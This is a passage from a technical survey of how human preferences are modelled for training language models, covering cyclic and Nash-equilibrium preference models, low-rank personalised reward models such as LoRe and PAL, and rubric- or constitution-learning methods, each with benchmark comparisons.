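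The paper's alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, gives each answer both a latent score and a vector:

s(A, B) = (a − b) + cyclic part

Here a and b are the latent scores, and the cyclic part is computed from the vectors as before. HodgeRank makes the same split for a fixed list of answers. When every pair has equal weight, an answer's score in the ranked part is its average log-odds against all the answers, with its log-odds against itself counted as zero.

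One experiment used constructed sets of four answers, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The hybrid and the vector model both learned to recognise the dominant answer first and the cycle afterwards. The hybrid was faster at the first step and more accurate at the end, even when the vector model had four coordinates, which in principle are enough to represent both patterns.

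On real data, the ranking and the cyclic part are not completely separate. The vectors in the cyclic part contribute nothing to the ranking only if they average zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is roughly half as long as a single answer's vector, so some answers had higher average log-odds than others in the supposedly cyclic part.

The table compares the three models on RewardBench 2, where each model must pick the best of four answers. It also compares the results of using each one to train an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

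| Test and size of preference model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 2 billion | 40.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 8 billion | 40.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 2 billion | 40.9 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 8 billion | 43.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 |

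The hybrid usually wins, but by small margins. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* highlights queries with several equally good answers, where the larger hybrid scored 74.5% and both rivals scored 73.5%, a difference of one query out of 102.

A training schedule that emphasises the ranked part early on raised the hybrid's AlpacaEval scores to 44.8 and 41.9. The cyclic part's weight is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranked part's weight falls from 2 to 1.58. The reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, scored 38.7 with the larger preference model, below the 40.6 for constant equal weights. The best results came from training that kept the cyclic part below half strength, which suggests that most of what is useful in these preferences can be ranked.

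### Gains from several dimensions

A vector model may also help with a problem unrelated to cycles. A language model trained against a single score can raise it by exaggerating whichever quality affects the score most, such as length. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the planes of a General Preference Model to prevent this.

For each query, the language model writes eight answers. In each of three planes, the method calculates each answer's average result against the other seven. It then rescales these averages so that all planes have the same spread, and adds them using the query's weights. An answer that does very well in one plane and badly in the others may end up with a low total. A monitor tracks how much of the variation comes from each plane. If one plane starts to dominate, the monitor reduces that plane's weight and tightens the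 penalty for drifting from the starting model.

This method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for a similar algorithm with a Bradley–Terry reward. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893. The win rate was 44.2% with one plane, 51.9% with two and 56.5% with three, and adding more did not help. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.7.

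The large gain suggests that several separate measures of quality are harder to exploit than one. It is not evidence of cyclic preferences, because the method averages each answer's results against the group, and in an evenly balanced cycle every average is zero. A plane that contained only such a cycle would therefore have no effect on training. Umer and colleagues describe the three planes as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but these names are an interpretation, since the preference model learned the planes from verdicts alone.

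### Choosing answers when none comes first

With a single scale, a developer can train a language model to produce the highest-scoring answers. In a cycle, every answer loses to another, so the aim has to change. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the best policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. They choose the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

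max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

P is the average probability that an answer drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. Because both sides have the same options, the best policy wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent. When both sides use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing its policy alone.

Rock–paper–scissors shows how this works. If a tie counts as half a win, a player who always chooses rock has a 0% win rate against one who always chooses paper. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has a 37.5% win rate against the same opponent. A player who chooses each a third of the time wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, whatever the opponent does. This gives a 50% win rate, and no other policy guarantees as much.

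Training a language model only against its current self cannot reliably reach this mixture. If the model mostly plays rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may keep cycling. Munos and colleagues reduce this cycling by training the model against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that an idealised form of the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of a game that also penalises moving away from the starting model.

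In a text summarisation test, the best version of the method beat a standard reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, according to an AI judge. The researchers do not claim their method is better, because the two methods relied on different preference models, and the quality of those models could explain the difference.

### Whether a random mixture is acceptable

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture can respect disagreement better than a single winner. In a version of their example, three groups of judges each care about one comparison and split evenly on the other two:

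| Group | Share of judges | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | B over A |
| 2 | 35% | A over C |
| 3 | 35% | C over B |

Together, the groups prefer B to A 65% of the time, and A to C and C to B 67.5% of the time each. Bradley–Terry training gives A a slightly higher score than the others, so a model that maximises the score always answers A. The equilibrium policy answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. If group 1 grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the score-maximising model switches to always answering B. The equilibrium policy shifts slightly, to 32% for A, 32% for B and 36% for C.

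In practice, the difference is smaller than in this comparison, because standard training also penalises drift from the starting model. When two answers have nearly equal scores, the penalty keeps their probabilities close to their starting values.

The equilibrium also does not protect minorities in general. It mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. In the earlier case where 55% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the equilibrium policy always gives A, the minority's last choice, whereas Bradley–Terry training puts B first. One advantage of the equilibrium here is that removing C from the dataset would not change its choice.

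Even in a true cycle, a mixture of answers treats the judges more equally than a single fixed answer, but it doesn't satisfy them better on average. With Condorcet's three judges, an equal mixture gives each judge their first, second and third choices a third of the time each. Always answering A gives one judge their first choice, one their second and one their third, so the average rank is the same. A model that received the judge's identity as input could give all three their first choice.

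A lottery therefore seems reasonable for a poem or a tone of voice when the model knows nothing about the user. It is harder to defend for advice about the tenant's deposit, because two people in the same position could get conflicting answers. If the cycle came from judges' errors, the lottery would also keep giving the wrong answer some of the time.

### Evidence on new domains

Cyclic models have one theoretical advantage when the data change. Bradley–Terry scores can depend on which pairs developers compare. Munos and colleagues point out that a model that reads both answers estimates a fixed quantity, the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the mix of pairs would not affect this estimate, though they acknowledge that it can when data are limited. The argument doesn't cover kinds of answers the model has never seen.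 It also doesn't fully apply to a vector model with few coordinates, which may have to compromise between pairs as a single scale does.

The benchmark results provide little evidence about transfer across domains, because the Skywork pairs already come from various domains and neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* withheld a domain from training in the RewardBench comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* did test transfer between language models, using a preference model built on a 2-billion-parameter base to train a 9-billion-parameter language model. The hybrid and its schedule reached 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.8% for Bradley–Terry.

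Umer and colleagues come closer, with some of their largest gains in coding and in mathematics and data tasks, which they regard as outside their training material. They interpret these gains as transfer. But Skywork covers various domains, so these tasks may not have been entirely new to the preference model. Training may also have drawn out coding skills the language model already had. In any case, better code is indirect evidence that the preference model would predict people's judgments of code.

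The weights that these models calculate for each query could help in a new domain, because they let the model emphasise different planes for a legal question and a joke. They could also hurt, because they may not suit queries unlike those in the training data. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, adapting the cyclic part to the query made little difference even on familiar kinds of query. Replacing the query-dependent weights on that part with a fixed weight lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points in three of four configurations and raised it by 0.4 points in the other.

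## How few dimensions do human preferences need?

A model that takes the judge's identity as an input could give each of Condorcet's three judges their first choice. Most people supply too few judgments to train a separate reward model for each of them, so low-rank preference models learn a few scoring functions from everyone's judgments together. Each person then has a short list of weights that sets how much each function counts for them.

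### Shared functions and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the score that person i gives to answer y to query x as

sᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢʙRʙ(x, y)

Person i's score for an option is a weighted sum of B shared basis functions, R₁ to Rʙ. The weights, wᵢ₁ to wᵢʙ, are nonnegative and sum to one. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' scores predicts the person's choice between them.

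Suppose the first function scores a thorough answer 3 and a short one 1, and the second scores them 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores the thorough answer 2.4 and the short one 1.2, so they prefer the thorough answer 77% of the time. Someone with the opposite weights prefers it 23% of the time.

Sharing greatly reduces the number of parameters. Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model that turns each query and answer into 4,096 numbers, and each basis function is a weighted sum of those numbers. For 1,000 people and, say, five basis functions, the count is:

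| | A separate function for each person | Five shared functions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | 0 | 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 |
| Personal parameters | 1,000 × 4,096 = 4,096,000 | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 |
| Total | 4,096,000 | 25,480 |
| Added by one more person | 4,096 | 5 |

The five dimensions describe only how people differ. The basis functions still depend on the large reward model that produces the 4,096 numbers, so a good fit with five functions would not mean that the preferences people share are simple.

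The functions also need not match qualities that anyone could name. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the same formula but allows any real numbers as weights, so we could replace two functions with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights, and get the same predictions. If everyone in the training population had the same weights, the data would determine only one blended function, not its components. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) works out how diverse the users must be for a method to learn the shared functions that matter for its decisions.

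### Ideal points and prototypes

A weighted sum has trouble with qualities that people want in moderation. If length is one of the features, a positive weight on it always favours the longer answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, offer an alternative based on the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In their first version, PAL-A, a small neural network places answers in a space where similar answers are close together. Each person has an ideal point p in this space and tends to prefer the nearer answer:

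P(A over B) = h( ‖B − p‖² − ‖A − p‖² )

Here ‖A − p‖ is the distance from answer A to the ideal point p, and h is a rising curve such as the logistic function. Someone whose ideal length is 200 words will prefer a 250-word answer to one of 100 or 500 words.

PAL-A keeps the number of personal parameters small by making each person's ideal point a weighted average of K shared prototype points. Chen and colleagues show that if the network is a linear map, the difference in distances splits into a part common to everyone and a weighted sum of K parts. In that case, PAL-A has nearly the same form as LoRe.

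The second version, PAL-B, lets the standard change with the query. Each prototype maps a query to a direction in the space of answers. A person's direction is a weighted average of the prototypes' directions, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in that direction. One prototype might point towards precision for the tenant's question about the deposit and towards surprise for the joke about landlords, while the person's weights stay the same. Bose and colleagues note that PAL-B is a special case of their formula.

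Averaging also limits which users the model can describe. If the prototypes prefer 100 and 300 words, no weighted average of those lengths can reach 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not generalise to new users outside the range the prototypes span.

### Predicting people from a handful of comparisons

For a new person, both methods freeze the shared part and fit only the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, if enough people helped to train the shared part, the number of comparisons needed from each new person grows with K and not with the number of features. The number of people the proof assumes grows with the square of the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 17 million people, ignoring constants. The proof shows that this many people are sufficient, not that they are necessary, and the experiments used far fewer.

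PAL's most striking result comes from a dataset of Reddit post summaries with artificial preferences, in which a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices, while a rival personalised method predicted about 55%. To do this, PAL only had to work out which of the two groups each user belonged to.

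Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated people and on two groups of real ones. The table gives accuracy on new people's choices.

| Test | New people | Comparisons from each | One score for everyone | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated, very diverse) | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

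The simulated people scored answers with a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. For the real Reddit workers, the gain over a single score was 6.2 points when each worker in the training set supplied 100 comparisons and 2.4 points when each supplied 150, so the advantage shrank as data increased.

The ten-point gain on PRISM is the most important result and the hardest to explain. Four two-way choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people, yet LoRe predicted new people as accurately as those it had trained on. Some later work makes this more believable. *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses a language model as a personalised reward model, reports 59.8% accuracy with one comparison per person, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. *PerSPL* (2026) tested LoRe on new users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language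 models. It tested 19 users at a time, and each supplied 12 comparisons. LoRe reached 78.4%, 2.7 points below the paper's own method.

These users are not typical. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users for its benchmark. Each user needed at least five comparisons, on queries that a language model classified as open to personal taste, and the benchmark kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. Personal weights should help most on comparisons like these.

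On some datasets, one dimension seems to be enough. Chen and colleagues found that PAL with a single prototype, and therefore no personalization, beat the previous best method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images. When they added red and blue filters to the images and gave two simulated groups opposite tastes in color, PAL's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single score. They suspect that the original preferences vary little because a few people supplied many of the judgments and all of them followed strict instructions. Judges who are told what to value will mostly apply those instructions rather than their own tastes.

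*P-GenRM*, by contrast, did best with 50 user prototypes, which raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 67.5%. This is compatible with the low-rank idea, because the 50 prototypes may lie in a space with few dimensions. But the number of dimensions that a dataset supports depends on who judged, what they compared and what the researchers told them to look for.

### What 21 categories cover

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) identifies named dimensions of human preference. The researchers took 18,319 single-exchange English comparisons from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. They showed GPT-4o each query, both answers and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely reasons for the choice. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct labels, then grouped similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied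 to at least 1% of comparisons. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Most comparisons had two categories.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say in the abstract that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". In the body of the paper, the figure is the share of the 4,469 labels that belong to one of the categories. That share differs from preference variation because a category with fewer labels can apply to more comparisons. "Concise" combines only 28 labels but applies to 15% of comparisons, while "engagement" combines 237 labels and applies to 11%.

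To measure how preferences vary between people, the researchers would have to give each person a weight for each category and predict choices left out of the fit, as LoRe does with its unnamed functions. Chatbot Arena is poorly suited to this because its 33,000 conversations came from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their categories to eigenfaces, a small set of standard images whose weighted sums approximate photographs of faces. We can measure the error in that approximation by comparing each sum with the original photograph. The 21 categories have no weights, so there is no sum to compare with anyone's judgments.

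The users also never gave these reasons. GPT-4o generated them after being given the winning answer, and it could probably have produced a plausible reason if the other answer had won. People do this too, as when Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected.

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the labels with 50 human raters, who each examined 20 comparisons. The raters saw which answer someone else had preferred and could tick any of five reasons or "other reason". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, far more often than reasons drawn at random, and "other reason" in 8.35% of cases. The researchers conclude that the categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the reasons look plausible to outsiders, because the raters were explaining other people's choices and could avoid "other reason" by ticking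 any of the five suggestions.

A more basic limitation is that a list of categories isn't enough to predict which answer a person will prefer. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that "conciseness" alone does not show whether a user wants more or less of it, so they told GPT-4o to phrase each preference as wanting more. This gives each preference a direction but not a weight. The list contains both "thoroughness" and "concise", and when one answer is more thorough and the other more concise, the list doesn't determine which should win. Someone would have to add weights or write a rubric for when each quality matters.

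The weights would probably have to change with the topic. Users asking about computer science almost never chose an answer for its humor, which mattered much more in the arts and humanities. The 1% threshold adds to the problem by removing qualities that matter only in small domains. Health accounts for 3.5% of the comparisons, so a quality that decided a quarter of the health comparisons and none of the others would apply to only 0.9% of the data and fall below the threshold.

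The categories pick out real differences between answers. GPT-4 ranked first among the language models overall, but on comparisons labelled "concise" it ranked third and GPT-3.5 ranked first. Training a model on those comparisons shortened its answers by 60%. Training produced a significant improvement for nearly 40% of the categories. The list is therefore a useful vocabulary for describing preferences, but the number 21 depends on the threshold and the mix of topics.

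### Types that pairwise judgments hide

LoRe and PAL require a record of who made each judgment, which many datasets lack. Without it, pooled judgments can easily hide the preferences of whole groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which half of the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. Every comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody had any preference.

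For example, suppose half the judges give long, medium and short answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. In the first group, 98% prefer long to short, and in the second only 2% do. However many pairs the developer collects, this population looks the same as one in which everyone is indifferent. But if each judge picks a favourite from all three answers, with probabilities given by the Luce model, the populations differ:

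| Population | Long over short, as a pair | Long, out of three | Medium, out of three | Short, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposite groups | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |

People in the divided population rarely pick the medium answer as their favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that these choices determine the whole distribution of weights, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the answers a person sees do not depend on their type.

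That guarantee requires unlimited data. The researchers also simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with each person making one choice. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each person's type and training a language model for each type. When people chose among three options instead of two, accuracy for the opposite types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with each person's true type known scored between 71% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap.

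The other solution is to record who judged what. If one person compares enough varied pairs, their judgments reveal their weights, but this takes at least as many pairs as there are features, which is impractical for 4,096 features. Low-rank models make it feasible because, once the shared functions are known, each new person adds only a few weights to estimate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when judgments are anonymous, the usual estimation methods cannot reliably measure how much preferences vary, and that two linked judgments from each person are enough to get around this.

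Hidden types are only one possible cause of disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for a pair that splits judges 50–50. The judges may be answering at random, they may hold stable but opposite preferences, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. All three explanations fit anonymous two-way choices equally well.

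Asking the same judge the same question twice, as Birnbaum did to detect slips, also shows how much of the disagreement between judges is stable. Suppose half the judges prefer A, half prefer B, and everyone slips 10% of the time. Two different judges then disagree 50% of the time, but one judge asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. The 32-point gap comes entirely from stable disagreement. If everyone were tossing a coin, both figures would be 50%. Letting judges abstain then distinguishes those without a preference from those who answer erratically.

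Saravanan and colleagues argue that a developer should treat the three cases differently, averaging out noise, personalising where people reliably differ, and asking for more information or abstaining where people have no preference. They tested the method only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that, for a judge of a given type, the second answer is independent of the first. A judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it would make the disagreement look more stable than it is.

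### Simple rules in place of weighted sums

All these models estimate how heavily a person weights each feature or function. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) studies what people do to a feature before they weigh it. Its example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people said they cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A plain weighted sum cannot express this, because it gives a patient with four dependents four times the credit of a patient with one.

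Their model has two stages. An editing rule first transforms each feature, for instance by turning the number of dependents into 0 for none and 1 for any. The model then adds up the edited features and compares the totals:

score(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

Here x₁ to x_d are the patient's features and h₁ to h_d are the editing rules, which the model learns from one person's judgments. A weighted sum is the special case in which each rule multiplies its feature by a constant. In an extended version, one feature can change the rule for another, so years of life gained might count only for patients without dependents.

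Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms. The order of presentation must not matter, and the rates at which A beats B and B beats C must determine the rate at which A beats C. Together with a technical condition that every win rate must be possible, these axioms imply that each option has a latent score. Another axiom requires that the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each separately, which makes the score a sum over features.

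The researchers describe their axioms as weaker than the classical ones, but the axioms still lead to a single scale for each person, which excludes some of the simple rules that motivated the work. One is tallying, in which a person counts how many features favour each patient. If three features rank the patients the way Condorcet's three judges ranked their answers, tallying produces the same cycle in one person's preferences.

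The researchers fitted separate models to 55 people in two studies and tested the models on held-out choices. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed known rules.

| Model | Study 1 (15 people) | Study 2 (40 people) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The editing rules helped when the decision-makers were known to use thresholds, but made almost no difference for real people. In the model fitted to one participant, the step from no dependents to one mattered far more than the step from one to two, and past crimes hardly mattered. This model predicted 78% of the person's choices, against 76% for a weighted sum, but the difference was well within the variation between test runs. The rules are a plausible description of how this person decided, but accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer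 them to a weighted sum.

The choice between the two models matters more for cases unlike the training data. If nearly all the patients in the data have zero, one or two dependents, a threshold and a weighted sum may fit equally well. But for a patient with six, the weighted sum gives three times the credit it gives for two, while the threshold gives no more than it does for two. The models could also disagree if a developer uses a preference for longer answers, learned from comparing paragraphs, to judge whole reports.

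Even if a model describes someone's decision rules accurately, some of those rules may not be worth copying. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cousins and colleagues give the example of shortcuts people take when tired of making decisions. They suggest that a readable model could let users find such a rule and replace it with one they endorse, although they have not yet tested whether users understand or trust the models.

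## Can preferences be compressed into a short list of written criteria?

The 21 categories that GPT-4o derived from Chatbot Arena comparisons are not enough to decide which of two responses is better, because nothing determines how much each category counts. One way to address this is to give an AI judge a written list of criteria, hide the original verdicts, and count how many of them the judge reproduces. If a few sentences were enough for the judge to reproduce most verdicts, those sentences would be a compact shared structure that people could also read and edit.

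### From judgments back to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this idea into a formal problem. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with the judgments and look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

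agreement(original judgments, judgments of model M using c)

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of judgments match. The method has five steps:

1. Show a language model a pair and its verdict, and ask for principles that would explain the verdict, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group principles that have similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle from each group, chosen at random.
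4. Ask a language model which answer each principle favours in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there.
5. Discard principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, and keep the top n.

Testing turned out to be essential. When the researchers skipped the last two steps, agreement fell on every dataset.

"Compression" here refers only to the length of the list, not the size of the language model that turns the list back into verdicts. A model that already shares most people's preferences could reproduce their verdicts from a list that adds almost nothing. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that such a list, or constitution, is hard to test on data where the model already tends to agree with people. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with a constitution as without one.

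They therefore reversed the labels, so that the judge had to choose the answers people had rejected. Constitutions learned from 65 pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels on 65 other pairs from 27% to 66%. The constitutions clearly contained some information, but perhaps not much. Reversing every choice GPT-4o made without a constitution would have given 73%, so the single instruction "choose the worse answer" would have done better if the judge had followed it faithfully. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, an early sign that a constitution's usefulness depends on the judge applying it.

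In a cleaner test, the researchers created artificial judgments from three arbitrary rules, including preferences for cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The constitutions improved agreement and often came close to the original rules. A judge has little reason to hold these preferences already, so the constitutions must have supplied them. But a short list was certain to capture these preferences, because the researchers had used one to create the data.

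With real judgments, a principle can agree with most preferences in one dataset and go against most in another. Findeis and colleagues tested individual principles on about 13,000 judgments. Choosing the answer that puts neutrality ahead of information matched 58% of the relevant verdicts in PRISM, which concentrates on controversial topics, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. Including this principle in a list would therefore help predict judgments in PRISM but make predictions worse in Chatbot Arena.

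### One pair at a time

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate method, Auto-Rubric. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads a query, two answers and the verdict, and writes criteria that would explain the verdict. It then ranks the answers by those criteria. If it ranks the wrong answer first, it receives a description of the error and revises the criteria, up to ten times.

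On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgments, the criteria recovered 86.1% of verdicts at first and 95.8% after revision. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the answers, the figure rose from 93.9% to 99.2%.

These rates are less impressive than they look, because the model is shown the winner before it writes the criteria, as GPT-4o was when it explained the Chatbot Arena choices. If the judge chose the wrong answer, the model will generate criteria to justify that choice. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticises methods of this kind because their criteria can inherit flaws in the labels. Inverse Constitutional AI is open to the same objection when it proposes principles, but it then tests each one on other pairs. Auto-Rubric checks criteria only on the pair they came from.

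In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of selecting criteria. When they selected criteria partly by how many of the differences between paired answers each one captured, AI judges using those criteria correctly predicted 65.0% of held-out judgments. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when they instead kept criteria that usually gave the preferred answer the higher score. The first method could select a criterion about length, for example, that separates many pairs but favours the preferred answer only half the time.

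### Selecting a varied core set

Auto-Rubric pools the criteria from ten pairs at a time and keeps a varied subset. It turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and scores a set R by its coding rate:

C = ½ ln det( I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|) )

|R| is the number of criteria, the columns of E are their vectors, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. If every vector has length 1, the entries of EᵀE are 1 for identical criteria and 0 for unrelated ones. The tolerance ε controls how finely the measure distinguishes between criteria. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5, which makes 1/ε² equal to 4.

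For one criterion, the determinant is 1 + 4 = 5, and half its natural logarithm is 0.80. With two criteria, each diagonal entry of the matrix is 1 + 4/2 = 3. If the criteria are unrelated, the other entries are 0 and the determinant is 3 × 3 = 9. If they are identical, the other entries are 2 and the determinant is 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5.

| Set of criteria | Determinant | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 5 | 0.80 |
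| The same criterion twice | 5 | 0.80 |
| Two unrelated criteria | 9 | 1.10 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one of them | 8.56 | 1.07 |
| Three unrelated criteria | 12.70 | 1.27 |

The copy lowers the score from 1.10 to 1.07 because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The method repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the score most and stops when new batches no longer add enough.

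On HelpSteer3, the gain fell below zero in the sixth batch and the process ended after the seventh. It had used 70 pairs and kept about 60 criteria. A language model then condensed these into five headings, each with four concrete checks:

- factual accuracy and consistency with the context
- compliance with the user's requirements
- clarity and structure
- complete and coherent coverage
- fidelity to the tone, characters and setting

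The list learned from UltraFeedback had similar headings, except that ethical responsibility replaced the last one. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also generates, checks and groups criteria, but for multimodal generation.

Xie and colleagues interpret the early stop as evidence that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. But part of the flattening comes from the formula, because the coding rate cannot exceed 2 with these settings. Ten unrelated criteria would score 1.68 and sixty would score 1.94, so the last fifty would add little even if every one were new. The fall below zero does indicate repetition, since unrelated criteria would never lower the score, but only in what one language model wrote about general conversations. The coding rate does not measure whether further criteria would predict more judgments.

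### How well the lists work

On RewardBench 2, the main test, the list from HelpSteer3 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 74.37% to 80.91%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Results varied little when Xie and colleagues repeated the process with different pairs.

They also tested the method with parts removed, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge. RM-Bench, the other benchmark in the table, covers chat, mathematics, code and safety.

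| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Criteria written once, with no revision | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Criteria revised without checking them | 81.98% | 85.79% |
| Core set chosen at random | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Flat list without headings | 81.14% | 87.41% |
| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |

The full method did best on both benchmarks. But randomly selected criteria achieved just over half its gain on RewardBench 2, so much of the benefit does not depend on choosing the right criteria.

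The list came from general conversation, but it also helped in most of the specialised parts of RM-Bench:

| Domain | No list | With list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70.37% | 77.00% | +6.63 |
| Mathematics | 89.29% | 91.89% | +2.60 |
| Code | 74.90% | 76.95% | +2.05 |
| Safety, where the model should refuse | 94.68% | 96.64% | +1.96 |
| Safety, where the model should answer | 85.42% | 85.35% | −0.07 |

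In one programming task, the user wanted a C++ function that returned a pair of values, and an answer returned a different type. The judge missed the error without the list but caught it with the list, under the general criterion about complying with requirements. That criterion applied to code, though the judge had to use its own knowledge of C++. These gains are good evidence that general criteria can help a judge find errors in other domains, but weaker evidence that the criteria capture what people in those domains prefer when several answers are correct.

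The list may also give a better training signal than a conventional reward model. Xie and colleagues had a judge label pairs using the list, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. On Arena-Hard, the model won 54.2% of comparisons, against 55.1% for one trained with a Skywork reward model. After correction for style, the figures were 57.0% and 50.3%, which suggests that the list rewarded padding less than the reward model did. The Skywork result came from another team's experiment, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

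Written criteria still have loopholes. Roy and colleagues asked a language model to write answers that would score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. About 30% of these attacks succeeded against criteria from Auto-Rubric and 52% against those from Inverse Constitutional AI. An AI verifier judged whether each attack succeeded, and people agreed with about 73% of the successes it identified.

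### What the judge contributes

Xie and colleagues describe going from 26 million pairs to 70 as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction, and conclude that the information needed for alignment is "highly compressible". This comparison leaves out what Qwen3 learned before it was given the list. Without any criteria, Qwen3-8B already scored 86.90% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.60% for the trained reward model of the same size. Across four benchmarks, the two were almost equal, at 81.84% and 81.98%. The judge also reasons in writing before each verdict and, on RewardBench 2, takes a majority vote of ten attempts, so it uses far more computation per comparison than a reward model that outputs a score directly.

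The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, look very different. The table shows averages over the same four benchmarks:

| Base model | Judge without list | Judge with list | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4% | 61.8% | 90.9% |

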